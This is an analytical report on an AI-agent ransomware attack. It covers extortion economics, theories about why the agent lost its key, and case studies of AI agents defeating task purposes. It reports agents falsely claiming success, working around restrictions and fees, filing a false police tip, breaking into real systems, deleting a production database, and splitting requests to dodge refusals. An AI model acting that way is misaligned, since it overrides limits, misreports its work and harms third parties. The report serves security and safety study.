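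Some attackers have almost no record. People working alone or in very small groups accounted for 17 percent of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, though only 6 percent in the third. Veeam warns that they may be improvising or unable to deliver what they promise, a description that fits a novice with an attack agent well. It adds that some want attention or have a political cause. Lower payments will discourage novices who want money, but they give those with other motives little reason to stop.

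### Payment bans

A ban on payments could cut extortionists' income without anyone first having to lose a decryption key. On December 3, 2026, the British government confirmed plans for one for the public sector, including hospitals, schools and councils, and for operators of critical infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the aim is to make these organizations unprofitable targets. The ban is not yet law, but the government intends to enact it through the National Security Bill.

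Other companies could still pay. The government had earlier proposed that they notify officials before paying, so that officials could block payments that broke sanctions law. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, found no mention of that plan in the new announcement. Medium and large organizations would instead have to report attacks within 72 hours and disclose payments after making them.

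In the Sophos survey, 72 percent of local and state government organizations paid the ransom, a higher share than in any other sector, so a ban could prevent many payments. But a ban deters only attackers who know about it and can tell which organizations it covers. Britain will not publish a full list of its critical infrastructure operators, and a government spokesperson did not answer when asked how the ban would deter attackers who cannot identify those operators.

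If attackers don't stop, the ban hurts victims without backups, because they can no longer pay to recover their data. Veeam cites two casino companies that extortionists attacked within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days of downtime. A hospital could face a similar choice with patients' lives at stake.

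### How few victims need to pay

Bans and distrust both work by reducing income, so their effect depends on how much income an extortionist needs. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues calculate criminals' profit by adding up the ransoms, less the cost of handling them, and subtracting the fixed cost of running the malware. A simpler version is enough here. Let *N* be the number of attacks, *s* the share of victims who pay, *R* the average payment and *K* the total cost. The profit is

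*N* × *s* × *R* − *K*.

Dividing by *N* gives the profit per attack. If *k* is the cost per attack, or *K* / *N*, extortion makes money when

*s* × *R* > *k*.

The cost of a ransom demand has to include failed break-ins. If only one attempt in 20 leads to a demand, each demand costs at least 20 times as much as an attempt.

GuidePoint's figures show how attacks can become unprofitable when fewer victims pay. In the third quarter of 2025, half of its clients paid an average of $240,000, or $120,000 per case when those who paid nothing are included. A year later, about 21 percent paid an average of $321,000, or roughly $66,000 per case. An operation that cost $90,000 per attack would have made money in the first quarter measured and lost money in the second. With so few cases, the change could be partly chance, and GuidePoint says its work leans toward severe attacks, where victims are more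 likely to consider paying.

Cheap attacks can survive much lower payment rates. The costs in the table are assumptions, as are two of the three average payments.

| Operation | Cost per attack | Average payment | Share that must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People attacking a large company | $50,000 (assumed) | $321,000 (GuidePoint's average) | 15.6% |
| Agent attacking a small company | $100 (assumed) | $20,000 (assumed) | 0.5% |
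| Agent, with a ransom cut to attract wary victims | $100 (assumed) | $2,000 (assumed) | 5% |

The human operation makes a modest profit when 20 percent of its victims pay. If a payment ban covered a fifth of its victims and the operation couldn't tell which ones, the payment rate would fall to 16 percent and the profit would almost disappear. The agent in the second row would still break even if 39 of every 40 payers stopped paying.

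Some human operations were already this cheap. Coveware says the exploit Cl0p used in the Accellion campaign reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. The campaign hit more than 100 organizations and probably earned tens of millions of dollars. If the exploit cost $300,000 and 25 victims paid a total of $20 million, the average payment of $800,000 would have covered the exploit more than twice over. Cl0p had repeated the method four times by the end of 2025.

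Extortionists can also demand less. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes Akira's approach as low-cost and high-volume, with lower demands and an above-average payment rate. An operator with a doubtful reputation could do the same, and cheap agents would let it cut the ransom further.

Cheaper break-ins may not lead to many more attacks if, as Lyne and MacColl argue for RUSI, groups already struggle to manage the victims they have. But an agent can also negotiate, and an operator who has lost the keys can skip the work of helping victims decrypt their data.

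### When fewer payments reduce total damage

Total damage is the number of attacks times the average loss per attack:

*D* = *N* × *L*.

Fewer payments should reduce *N*, but they also affect *L*. Let *b* be the share of victims who restore everything from backups and *q* the chance that a victim who pays gets its data back. If each attack locks ten units of data and nobody else recovers any, the average loss is

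*L* = 10 × (1 − *b* − *s* × *q*).

When keys work (*q* = 1), each victim that refuses to pay adds to the loss unless it has a backup. Refusing causes no further data loss when the keys are gone (*q* = 0). The table compares invented cases in which keys work.

| Change | Attacks | Restore from backups | Pay | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40% | 30% | 3 | 300 |
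| Distrust; attacks fall by a quarter | 75 | 40% | 10% | 5 | 375 |
| Distrust; attacks fall by half | 50 | 40% | 10% | 5 | 250 |
| Better backups; attacks fall by a quarter | 75 | 60% | 10% | 3 | 225 |

If victims stop paying because they distrust attackers, total damage falls only if attacks drop by more than 40 percent. If they stop because they have better backups, any drop in attacks reduces total damage. Two countries could therefore report the same fall in payments but see opposite changes in data lost.

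Attacks may also drop suddenly. Suppose a human operation costs $50,000 per attack, and the potential victims are 100 large companies with ransoms of $1 million each and 900 small ones with ransoms of $20,000 each. If 30 percent of victims pay, extortionists attack only the large companies. At 10 percent, they still attack all 100, because each attack brings in $100,000 on average. Below 5 percent, they stop altogether.

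Now suppose that 2 percent of victims pay and the extortionists use an agent that costs $100 per attack and loses every key. An attack brings in an average of $400 from a small company and $20,000 from a large one, so the agent attacks all 1,000 companies, even though this payment rate would have put the human operation out of business. If 40 percent of victims again restore from backups and a small company has a tenth as much data as a large one, the large companies lose 600 units and the small ones 540. The total of 1,140 is nearly four times the 300 units that the human operation destroyed when 30 percent of victims paid.

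This result depends on the number of attacks growing tenfold. With the original 100 large targets and the same backups, an agent that loses every key destroys twice as much per attack as the human attackers in the first row of the table. It therefore does less total damage only if it carries out fewer than half as many attacks.

An extortionist's income is also a poor measure of the harm done. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 people in 17 countries, puts the average cost of recovering from an attack at $1.7 million, excluding any ransom. Coveware's latest figures show that about one victim in five pays, and that the average payment is about $1 million. An extortionist therefore collects an average of roughly $200,000 per attack, about an eighth of the recovery cost. Agents could also make it worthwhile to attack small companies, which are less prepared. In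 the Sophos survey, 34 percent of companies with 100 to 250 employees stopped an attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46 percent of those with 3,001 to 5,000.

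## Whether the missing key shows a literal goal, a mistake or intent

How often agents will lose keys depends on why JADEPUFFER's agent lost this one. If it treated encryption as the whole job, it will probably keep losing keys until its operator writes better instructions. If it was trying to set up a ransom payment and wrote bad code, this should happen less often as models get better at coding. If the operator never meant to collect a ransom, a better model would only do the damage more efficiently.

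These explanations can overlap because some concern the agent and others the operator. An operator who did not care about payment might have told an agent only to encrypt, and the agent might have done exactly that.

### What each explanation leads us to expect

If an agent pursued encryption for its own sake, we would expect it to encrypt thoroughly, neglect anything that mattered only after the encryption, and stop once the records were unreadable and the ransom note was in place.

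If the agent was trying to get paid and the missing key was a mistake, we would expect it to have taken some steps that make sense only if somebody will restore the data. We would also expect the mistake to have produced no error message, since the agent corrected the errors it could see.

An operator who never meant to collect had no use for a contact address or recoverable data, except as a disguise.

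| What happened | If the agent pursued only encryption | If the agent aimed at payment and made a mistake | If the operator never meant to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent kept the encrypted records | Expected | Expected | Useful only as a disguise |
| It printed the key under a label but did not save it | The failure to save is expected, the label less so | Expected | Printing the key served no purpose |
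| It left a note with a contact address | Expected if the operator asked for a note | Expected | Useful only as a disguise |
| It then deleted other databases | Unexpected unless the operator asked for it | Expected only if it believed that copies existed | Expected |
| The operator used the same email address again | No bearing | No bearing | Unexpected |

None of these details rules out any of the explanations. The operator's intent is also very hard to test, because almost any sign that someone wanted payment could be part of a disguise.

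### Whether anyone really lost the key

All three explanations depend on the key being gone. Clark wrote in his first report that the agent "never persisted or transmitted" it, but the code he published shows that it was transmitted. The script ran on the Langflow server and connected to the victim's database over the network. It used the database's own function to encrypt the data, so it had to include the key in the command it sent.

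The key therefore reached the victim's server in readable form. MySQL can log every command it receives. This log is off by default, but a company that had switched it on might find the key there and restore the records without paying the ransom. A recording of the network traffic would also contain the key if the connection was unencrypted.

The printed copy may also have gone back to the agent. Keysight's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) explains that an attacker using the Langflow flaw can read a command's output by putting it in an error message, because the server catches errors in the code it receives and includes them in its reply. Whether ordinary printed output also reaches the attacker depends on how the attacker packages the code. In the second attack, Clark saw the agent deliberately use an error message to confirm that it had written a file.

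Clark does not describe how the scripts' output reached the agent in the first attack, but the agent must have received it. It printed lists of stored files and then fetched some of them by name. When a storage server replied in a format the agent had not requested, its next script read that format. It gave up on forging a login token after learning that the server used a custom secret. The encryption script printed the key the same way the other scripts printed their results, so the agent probably received the key too.

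If it did, the key was in the agent's session log, at least for a while. An agent that planned to report the key to its operator at the end of the job could have written exactly the same code. The operator might then have had the key and been able to decrypt the records after a payment. Clark's conclusion that the records are unrecoverable is reasonable, but it holds only if the victim's server kept no trace of the key and the operator's log either is gone or was never checked.

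### Signs that the agent had payment in view

The agent stored each encrypted record with three identifying fields that anyone restoring the records would need. It also converted the encrypted data to ordinary text characters, a common precaution against garbling. Neither step was necessary if the goal was only to make the data unreadable.

This is weak evidence, though, because many published examples of database code do the same things, and a model could copy the pattern without reasoning about its purpose. The agent also deleted the table of earlier configuration versions without making an encrypted copy, so even a working key would not have restored them.

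The comment in the deletion script about "high-ROI" databases and existing backups is more informative. The agent would have little reason to think about returns if it aimed only to encrypt, and no reason to care about backups if it wanted only damage. The comment suggests that the agent had some idea of extortion for profit, in which the attacker takes a copy of the data and sells it back. But models often write comments that give a plausible reason for code, whether or not that reason influenced it.

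The claim about backups may be true, though Clark found no evidence for it. *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, quotes Clark as saying that a person supplied a staging server for stolen data. He also said that someone had obtained the database credentials in an earlier compromise.

Somebody could probably log in to the victim's database before the agent arrived, and could have copied it then without Sysdig seeing. The operator might also have told the agent that copies existed when they did not, or the agent might have treated a planned step as a finished one. Clark's first report lists the server named in the comment as a staging server. If he meant that server, Trend Micro is wrong to think the model probably invented the address.

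If the agent wrongly believed it had copies, deleting the originals would still fit an attempt to get paid. The deletion fits a literal goal only if the operator asked for it. This is the best reason to think the agent made a mistake rather than pursued a literal goal, but the evidence for it is mostly one line of commentary.

### The rehearsal hypothesis

Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026), an opinion column published on July 17, argues that the operator deliberately left out the means of collecting a ransom. The columnist reasons that breaking in is cheap and fairly safe to test because an attacker can use borrowed credentials and other people's computers. Getting paid is riskier because a wallet, an inbox or a system for storing keys can lead investigators to its owner. A careful criminal would therefore rehearse the break-in on an unimportant target and add the means of payment later.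 The columnist suspects this happened but says the evidence does not prove it.

The argument works only if someone careless enough to forget about payment would also have been careless about the intrusion. The columnist calls the attack "precise everywhere except the one place precision would matter" to someone who wanted a ransom.

The agent made errors throughout the intrusion but was good at correcting them. When it created an administrator account, it ran a separate command to produce the scrambled form of the password that the database stores. Clark thinks that command may have returned nothing, which would have left the stored password blank. The agent did not check the result and discovered the problem 12 seconds later, when it tried to log in and failed.

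The missing key is a similar oversight, but no error message revealed it because the encryption script ran to the end and reported success. An agent that learns from error messages should therefore be much better at breaking in than at preparing for recovery, even if both are its goals.

The uneven work that the columnist finds suspicious may also have come from an unskilled operator using a capable model. The model supplied the technical ability, but the operator decided what to ask for. Aaron Walton, the Expel analyst whom Scholes quotes, thinks the operator was unskilled.

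People who write ransomware themselves can be just as uneven in skill. The Nitrogen group could break into companies and write software to attack their VMware servers, but it made a basic mistake about recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Nitrogen ransomware programmers lock themselves out of a payment* describes how the software damaged its own public key by replacing eight bytes with zeros. Veeam's analysis suggests a common off-by-one error, in which a program counts or measures one place too far.

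Leaving out the key would not have made the operator much safer either. The operator was already running a command server and a staging server that police might trace, and saving a short key on one of them would have added little risk. The note also included an email address, though the columnist expects a careful criminal to avoid inboxes.

The column is also wrong to call the Bitcoin address "permanently empty". Its balance is zero only because someone moves each deposit out. The address could still be a placeholder if that person has no connection to the operator, but someone would have collected any ransom sent there.

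Three days after the column appeared, Clark reported that the same email address had turned up in ENCFORGE, which is designed to let an operator recover the keys. We would expect this after a rehearsal, but also from someone who wanted money all along and had found better software. A cautious planner is unlikely to have kept using the address after Sysdig published it. ZeroFox considers the operator likely to be financially motivated.

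An Insurance Journal column cites NotPetya as a precedent. NotPetya struck shipping firms, drug makers and government agencies around the world in 2017. According to the column, it demanded Bitcoin, but its payment email stopped working within hours and nobody, including its creators, could reverse the encryption. Investigators eventually concluded that a state had disguised sabotage as crime.

NotPetya is a good reason to consider sabotage, but irreversible encryption alone is not enough to establish it, because Nitrogen's fault also makes files unrecoverable. Evidence about the target would help more. A state that wanted to cause damage would choose a victim whose losses served its purposes, and Sysdig has not said whose database the agent attacked. The columnist offers no political motive and assumes that nobody cared about the target, which fits a rehearsal better than the comparison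 with NotPetya.

### VECT 2.0 and the lost nonces

VECT 2.0, a ransomware-as-a-service program that Check Point Research analyzed in April 2026, shows how people who want ransoms can write software that cannot restore files.

VECT's cipher needs both the key and a nonce, a random number that the software uses only once, to decrypt data. VECT encrypts a file of up to 128 kilobytes in one piece and adds the nonce to the end, so an extortionist with the key can fully restore the file.

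In a larger file, VECT encrypts four chunks of up to 32 kilobytes each, starting at the beginning and at the quarter, halfway and three-quarter marks. It generates a new nonce for each chunk but stores them all in the same place in memory, so each one overwrites the last and only the fourth is saved at the end of the file. A nonce is 96 bits long, so there are about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> possibilities, far too many to try.

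For a 1-gigabyte file, the calculation is:

- VECT encrypts 4 × 32 = 128 kilobytes.
- The first three chunks, 3 × 32 = 96 kilobytes, are permanently lost.
- The last 32 kilobytes are recoverable with the key.
- The rest of the file, more than 99.98 percent of it, stays unencrypted.

The loss is the same 96 kilobytes for any larger file, so its share of the file shrinks as the file grows.

| File size | Permanently lost | Share of the file |
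|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 KB | Nothing | 0% |
| Just over 128 KB | About 96 KB | 75% |
| 1 MB | 96 KB | 9.4% |
| 100 MB | 96 KB | 0.09% |
| 1 GB | 96 KB | 0.009% |

Check Point Research's breakdown of what VECT encrypts supports calling the first three quarters of a large file unrecoverable only when the file is just above the size threshold. Check Point Research says this of every large file, however, and calls VECT a wiper. That word is too strong for most large files if it means that the contents are gone.

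The damage can still be serious, because the first lost chunk is at the start of the file, where many formats keep the information programs need to open it. A 1-gigabyte database with 16-kilobyte pages would lose six of its 65,536 pages. The ordinary database software might then be unable to open the file, though a specialist might recover much of the rest. A long text log would lose three passages, but the rest would remain readable. Paying the ransom would return only the fourth chunk, so a victim with mostly large files would do better to spend the money on specialists.

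VECT's operators seem to have wanted ransoms. They set up a negotiation site, recruited affiliates and offered to decrypt up to four small files for each victim as a free test. The test would succeed if the files were under 128 kilobytes, so a victim could see it work, pay, and then find that the decryptor failed on anything larger. Developers who tested only small files would also have missed the fault.

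The other faults in VECT point to general incompetence. The software accepts settings for faster or more thorough encryption and then ignores them. The Windows version never runs its three checks for researchers' tools. In the Linux version, the developers tried to disguise some text by scrambling it, but they scrambled it twice, which restored the original. A saboteur who wanted only to prevent recovery would have had no reason to spoil the parts that hide the software from researchers.

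Some coverage attributed VECT's problems to AI. Check Point Research raised that possibility about one detail, a list of countries where the Linux and VMware versions do not run. The list covers former Soviet states, including Ukraine, which most ransomware groups removed from such lists after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Check Point suggests that either a language model wrote the code from older training data or the developers reused old code.

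Tom's Hardware's *Ransomware accidentally destroys all files larger than 128KB, preventing decryption* offers AI tools and old code as possible explanations for VECT's major faults in general. Check Point Research did not make that connection, and there is no evidence that an AI model wrote the code that loses the nonces.

### Sicarii and the discarded private key

Sicarii's fault is closer to JADEPUFFER's because a whole key is missing. In an alert quoted by Computer Weekly, Halcyon explains that the software creates a new key pair on the victim's machine each time it runs, encrypts with that pair, and then discards the private key.

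With ordinary key wrapping, the extortionist would already hold the private key. Sicarii's developers generated the key pair in the wrong place, so the program discards the only copy of the private key.

Halcyon gives little support for the idea that AI played a part in the error. It says "with moderate confidence" that the developers "may have used" AI-assisted tools, which "could have contributed" to the error. Even if the developers did use such tools, the tools might not have contributed to this error. The published passage gives no evidence from the code, such as comments in a model's style.

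The only direct testimony about AI in Check Point Research's *Sicarii Ransomware* (2026) concerns the group's leak site, where it publishes stolen data, and not the missing key. Sicarii's spokesperson told the researchers that the group had used AI tools to build the site. The spokesperson claimed to handle only the website and communications, and said that others wrote the ransomware.

Check Point Research described the software as credible ransomware that encrypts each file with its own random key, and did not mention the key pair or the fault. The two companies may have examined different versions. Over several months, one account had uploaded about 250 files to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, most of them apparently variants of Sicarii or programs for loading it, which looks like someone testing the software during development.

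The group's motives are also unclear. Its spokesperson claimed three to six victims had paid in about a month, and described negotiating one ransom down to about $10,000. But the group called its first publicly listed victim "just a test". It also presented itself as Israeli or Jewish and offered incentives for attacking Arab or Muslim states, but wrote poor Hebrew and fluent Russian. Check Point Research suspects the identity may be false and thinks the group might be trying to influence opinion.

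Sicarii's behavior is also ambiguous. After encrypting the victim's files, it installs a script that damages the startup files and wipes disks the next time the machine starts. Check Point Research interprets this as a way to put pressure on victims. That would work poorly if the script destroys the encrypted files, because a decryptor would have nothing left to decrypt. Inexperienced criminals could have discarded the key by mistake, or people who wanted attention might not have cared about keeping it. Sicarii therefore leaves the same uncertainty about motive as JADEPUFFER, although people developed and ran Sicarii.

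### What a missing key can establish about goals

A missing key is evidence for one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation. This can be written as

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if there was a mistake / chance of the evidence if the goal was literal).

Suppose a mistake and a literal goal start out equally likely. If both lead to a missing key equally often, the missing key leaves the odds even. Now suppose an agent seeking payment is twice as likely to write the comment about returns and backups as an agent pursuing a literal goal. The odds become 2 to 1 in favor of a mistake, or a probability of about 67 percent. The factor of two is a guess, but a much larger one would be hard to defend because models write comments so freely.

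The developers of VECT and Nitrogen had the same goal as any other extortionist and still made recovery impossible, so a broken decryptor can happen without a machine misunderstanding its task. We cannot infer from these cases how often people make such mistakes, or whether agents lose keys more often than people do, because researchers write about ransomware with striking faults more readily than about ransomware that works.

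For JADEPUFFER, the most likely explanation is that a careless operator wanted money and the agent, which had some idea that the aim was extortion, overlooked a step that produced no error. A literal goal is only slightly less likely. Deliberate sabotage or a rehearsal is less likely still, mainly because the email address was reused and omitting the key did little to protect the operator.

The operator's instructions would be more useful than all the other evidence, though they might be able to show only that the missing key was a mistake, not that the agent took its goal literally. If the operator told the agent to make sure that paying victims could recover their data, an agent following the instructions literally would have saved the key, so not saving it was a mistake. If the operator told it only to encrypt the database and leave a note, both explanations would remain possible, because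 an agent that understood why its operator wanted the encryption could still have written the same faulty script.

An agent that overlooked the key by mistake should save it once someone mentions that the operator hopes to be paid, or asks it to check its work, while one that treated encryption as the whole job might need an explicit order to keep the key. Researchers could test which explanation fits by giving an agent the same task many times in a closed test environment, changing only what they tell it about the purpose, and counting how often it keeps the key. They can't make that comparison from a single attack recorded from the victim's side.

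## Whether AI agents lose sight of the purpose behind a task

In several tests and accidents from 2025 and 2026, AI agents followed their instructions but defeated the purpose of the task. Most of these cases come from office work, programming or security exercises. The few that involve extortion did not test whether an agent returns data after the victim pays.

### Specification gaming, incompetence and side effects

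Specification gaming means meeting the stated measure of success while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent told to make a program pass all its tests might delete the tests that fail, which leaves the program no better. Developers usually call it reward hacking when a model learns such shortcuts in training, where they score its output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for two of its Claude models lists reward hacking among the risks the company evaluated.

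An agent that tries to repair the program but writes faulty code is merely incompetent, and the programmer can see the problem because the tests still fail. A side effect is harm outside the task, such as when the agent repairs the program but deletes a colleague's files to make room on the disk.

A literal subgoal works like specification gaming, with a step such as encryption taking the place of the score. In extortion, the three failures would look like this:

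| Failure | Example in extortion | Who loses more data | Whether a more capable model helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The agent counts encrypted files and never checks that anyone can restore them | Victims who pay | Not unless it also looks past the measure |
| Incompetence | The agent tries to save the key, but its code fails | Victims who pay | Yes |
| Side effect | The agent deletes a database that was in its way | Every victim without a backup out of its reach | Only if it recognizes what to leave alone |

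Side effects could do the most damage per attack. In the earlier example, where each attack locks ten units of data and 40 percent of victims have backups, losing every key raises the average loss from three units to six. If the agent deletes the data instead, the average loss is six units when all the backups survive and ten when none do.

### Agents that reported success

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI assistants. Each agent had email, chat, file storage and permission to run commands on its own virtual machine. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February trying to make the agents fail.

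In one case, a researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a fictional password secret, then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After some pressure from the researcher, it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. Once the researcher confirmed, the agent wiped its own mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The agent's owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

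The agent destroyed something useful, failed to do what the researcher wanted and reported success. The researcher had pushed for the deletion and approved the reset, so the agent did not choose destruction unprompted. But a similar false report would be worrying for an extortionist, who might read "keys saved" and not discover the error until a victim paid.

The agents could also take instructions literally. The team told one to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering the same messages because nobody had told it when to stop. The team spent several days rewording the instruction to correct this, which was possible because the repeated replies, unlike a missing key, were easy to see.

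Another agent refused to hand over a Social Security number when a researcher asked for it directly. But when the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it, including the number, bank details and medical information.

The agents did not always behave this way. When a researcher asked one to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, it sensibly stopped after about three minutes. In a harder version of the task, it started two programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. Shapira and colleagues also found that the agents usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously, which would give an attentive operator chances to mention the key.

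The team wanted to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they happen. It also let untrusted people talk to the agents, which OpenClaw advises against, so its results are a poor guide to how often a well-run agent would go wrong.

### Working around restrictions

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a set of incidents from its own testing and everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

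- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task.

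In the best-known case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model filled in a police tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

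The model left the name and contact fields empty, so it may have followed the rule about personal data while missing the obvious reason for having rules at all. An operator who gives an agent a list of things not to touch has the same problem, because a rule against damaging encrypted records does not protect the customer database next to them.

Persistence is a different problem from specification gaming. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. It got the data it was after, but at someone else's expense, which makes this a side effect. A criminal operator would mostly welcome a persistent agent, but persistence also makes a badly chosen task more harmful. When a server blocked one of the deletions in the JADEPUFFER attack, an agent inclined to stop would have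 left that database intact.

An incident in July 2026 looks more like specification gaming. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be working on a cybersecurity problem broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to its test. A score obtained that way would not have measured the skill being tested.

That incident led Anthropic to review its own security tests, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve secret text from a fictional target, and none of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

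Anthropic describes this as recklessness, "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". The models never pursued a goal beyond the exercise they had been given, and in some cases they tried to stop. An internal research model ended its attack when it realized it was not in a simulation, though it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns. To measure recklessness, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

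Information about the purpose did change some models' behavior. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 attack with added signs that nobody had authorized it, the model went ahead significantly less often. But with Mythos 5, making it clearer that the targets were real had little effect until the evidence was unambiguous. If attack agents respond to context as Opus 4.7 did, one sentence explaining that the operator needs to restore the data could keep them from losing many keys.

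### Deleting a company's live data

In April 2026, Cursor, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume instead of asking for help. The disruption lasted 30 hours.

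The volume held both the live data and the recent backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The cloud provider, Railway, let a single request erase a volume and its backups without confirmation, and the agent had found an access token with far broader permissions than anyone at PocketOS had realized.

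Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so the deletion was a side effect. An extortion agent that did the same would leave its operator with nothing to sell back and the victim with no backup on that volume. But *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, a short news item, reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data, which makes the outcome less drastic than the early coverage suggested. It also notes that part of the story comes from the chatbot's own account of its actions.

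A hurried employee with the same token could have made the same request. To decide whether agents are worse, we would need to know how often agents and employees make such mistakes in comparable work, and we can't learn that from one dramatic accident.

### What *Ransomware 3.0* measured

The laboratory study closest to this question is *Ransomware 3.0*, which describes the prototype that writes its own attack code. The prototype's developers, at New York University, tested two downloadable models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They used 30 sets of files, ten each for a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, and planted ten sensitive files in each set.

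| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted and ordinary files that the scan found | 98% | 98% |
| Sensitive files that the model identified | 63% | 69% |
| Selected files that the attack then hit | 90% | 96% |
| Server runs in which encryption worked | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Working encryption code that matched the published cipher | 1 of 8 | All |
| Runs that produced a ransom note | All | All |
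| Restoring files after payment | Not tested | Not tested |

The researchers deliberately left out negotiation and payment, and they did not let the models handle keys. The instructions required the encryption code to accept a key from outside, and the surrounding program had a built-in public key for wrapping it. The agents therefore had no opportunity to forget the key, so the study cannot show whether they would have.

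It does provide evidence of incompetence. In seven of eight runs, the smaller model's code encrypted files but implemented the cipher incorrectly, for example by reversing the order of some bytes. An extortionist could correct for most of these errors by adapting the decryptor, but the researchers note that in rare cases an error could make the files unrecoverable. The larger model made no such errors, as we would expect if more capable models make fewer mistakes of this kind.

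The researchers let the models choose between stealing, encrypting and destroying files. When measuring success, they counted destruction as the correct choice on the industrial controller, and both models chose it every time. The code overwrote the files repeatedly before deleting them, and the system then wrote its note as usual. Destruction makes sense for sabotage, which the researchers included among an attacker's possible aims. But if someone reused the design to collect ransoms, it would act as a wiper on any controller it reached.

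The researchers also never gave the models the whole plan. To avoid refusals, they split the attack into separate requests that each looked legitimate. A model that receives only a request for encryption code cannot know that someone may later pay to reverse the encryption. Criminals have the same reason to hide the plan, which removes the information an agent would need to look beyond the literal task.

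Refusals did not reliably prevent damage. The larger model often refused to display the contents of sensitive files, and completed that step in only 10 to 40 percent of runs, depending on the machine. But the attack continued without that step. In one server run, the system encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files after the model had refused to display them.

### A model that helped set the price

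Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) provides the best evidence that a model can work toward getting victims to pay. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, but did not encrypt anything.

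Claude helped with the break-ins, then analyzed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. The demands in the ransom notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours and penalties for delay. Claude also drew up what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which compared extorting the organization with selling its data or threatening individuals named in the files.

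An agent focused only on a literal subgoal, such as copying files, would not have needed a profit plan. One of Anthropic's examples also lists destroying backups and encrypting the whole network as things the stolen access made possible, but the campaign relied on theft. Besides threats, the examples include promises to delete the data after payment and an offer to send a sample file as proof.

Anthropic labels these examples as simulated, so their exact wording is not evidence of what the model wrote. The operator also seems to have told Claude the commercial purpose, since one example includes a request to turn access into money and Claude consulted a file of the operator's standing instructions throughout. The campaign therefore shows that a model can serve a commercial purpose it is given, but not that it will infer one from an order to break in. Writing a promise in a ransom note is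 also easy, and Anthropic reports no case in which a victim paid and the model had to make sure the promise was kept.

### Whether newer models infer purpose better

Some results suggest that models are becoming more careful. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's rate of destructive behavior in one programming test as 18 to 25 percent, compared with 40 to 48 percent for Opus 4.6. These rates are probably much higher than in normal use because they come from a "prefill" test, in which the model continues a response that the tester has begun.

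According to the same notes, Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos Preview got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01 percent of individual responses. Even a small risk adds up over a long job. If each of 600 steps, roughly the number of pieces of code JADEPUFFER's agent issued, independently carried a 0.01 percent risk, the chance of at least one such action would be 1 − 0.9999<sup>600</sup>, or about 6 percent. The rate may be different for an attack agent, which would meet far more restrictions than a model doing office work.

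Progress has not been steady. Mythos 5, which came after Mythos Preview, was the most reckless model in Anthropic's September tests. Anthropic could not find a single cause, and it warns that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

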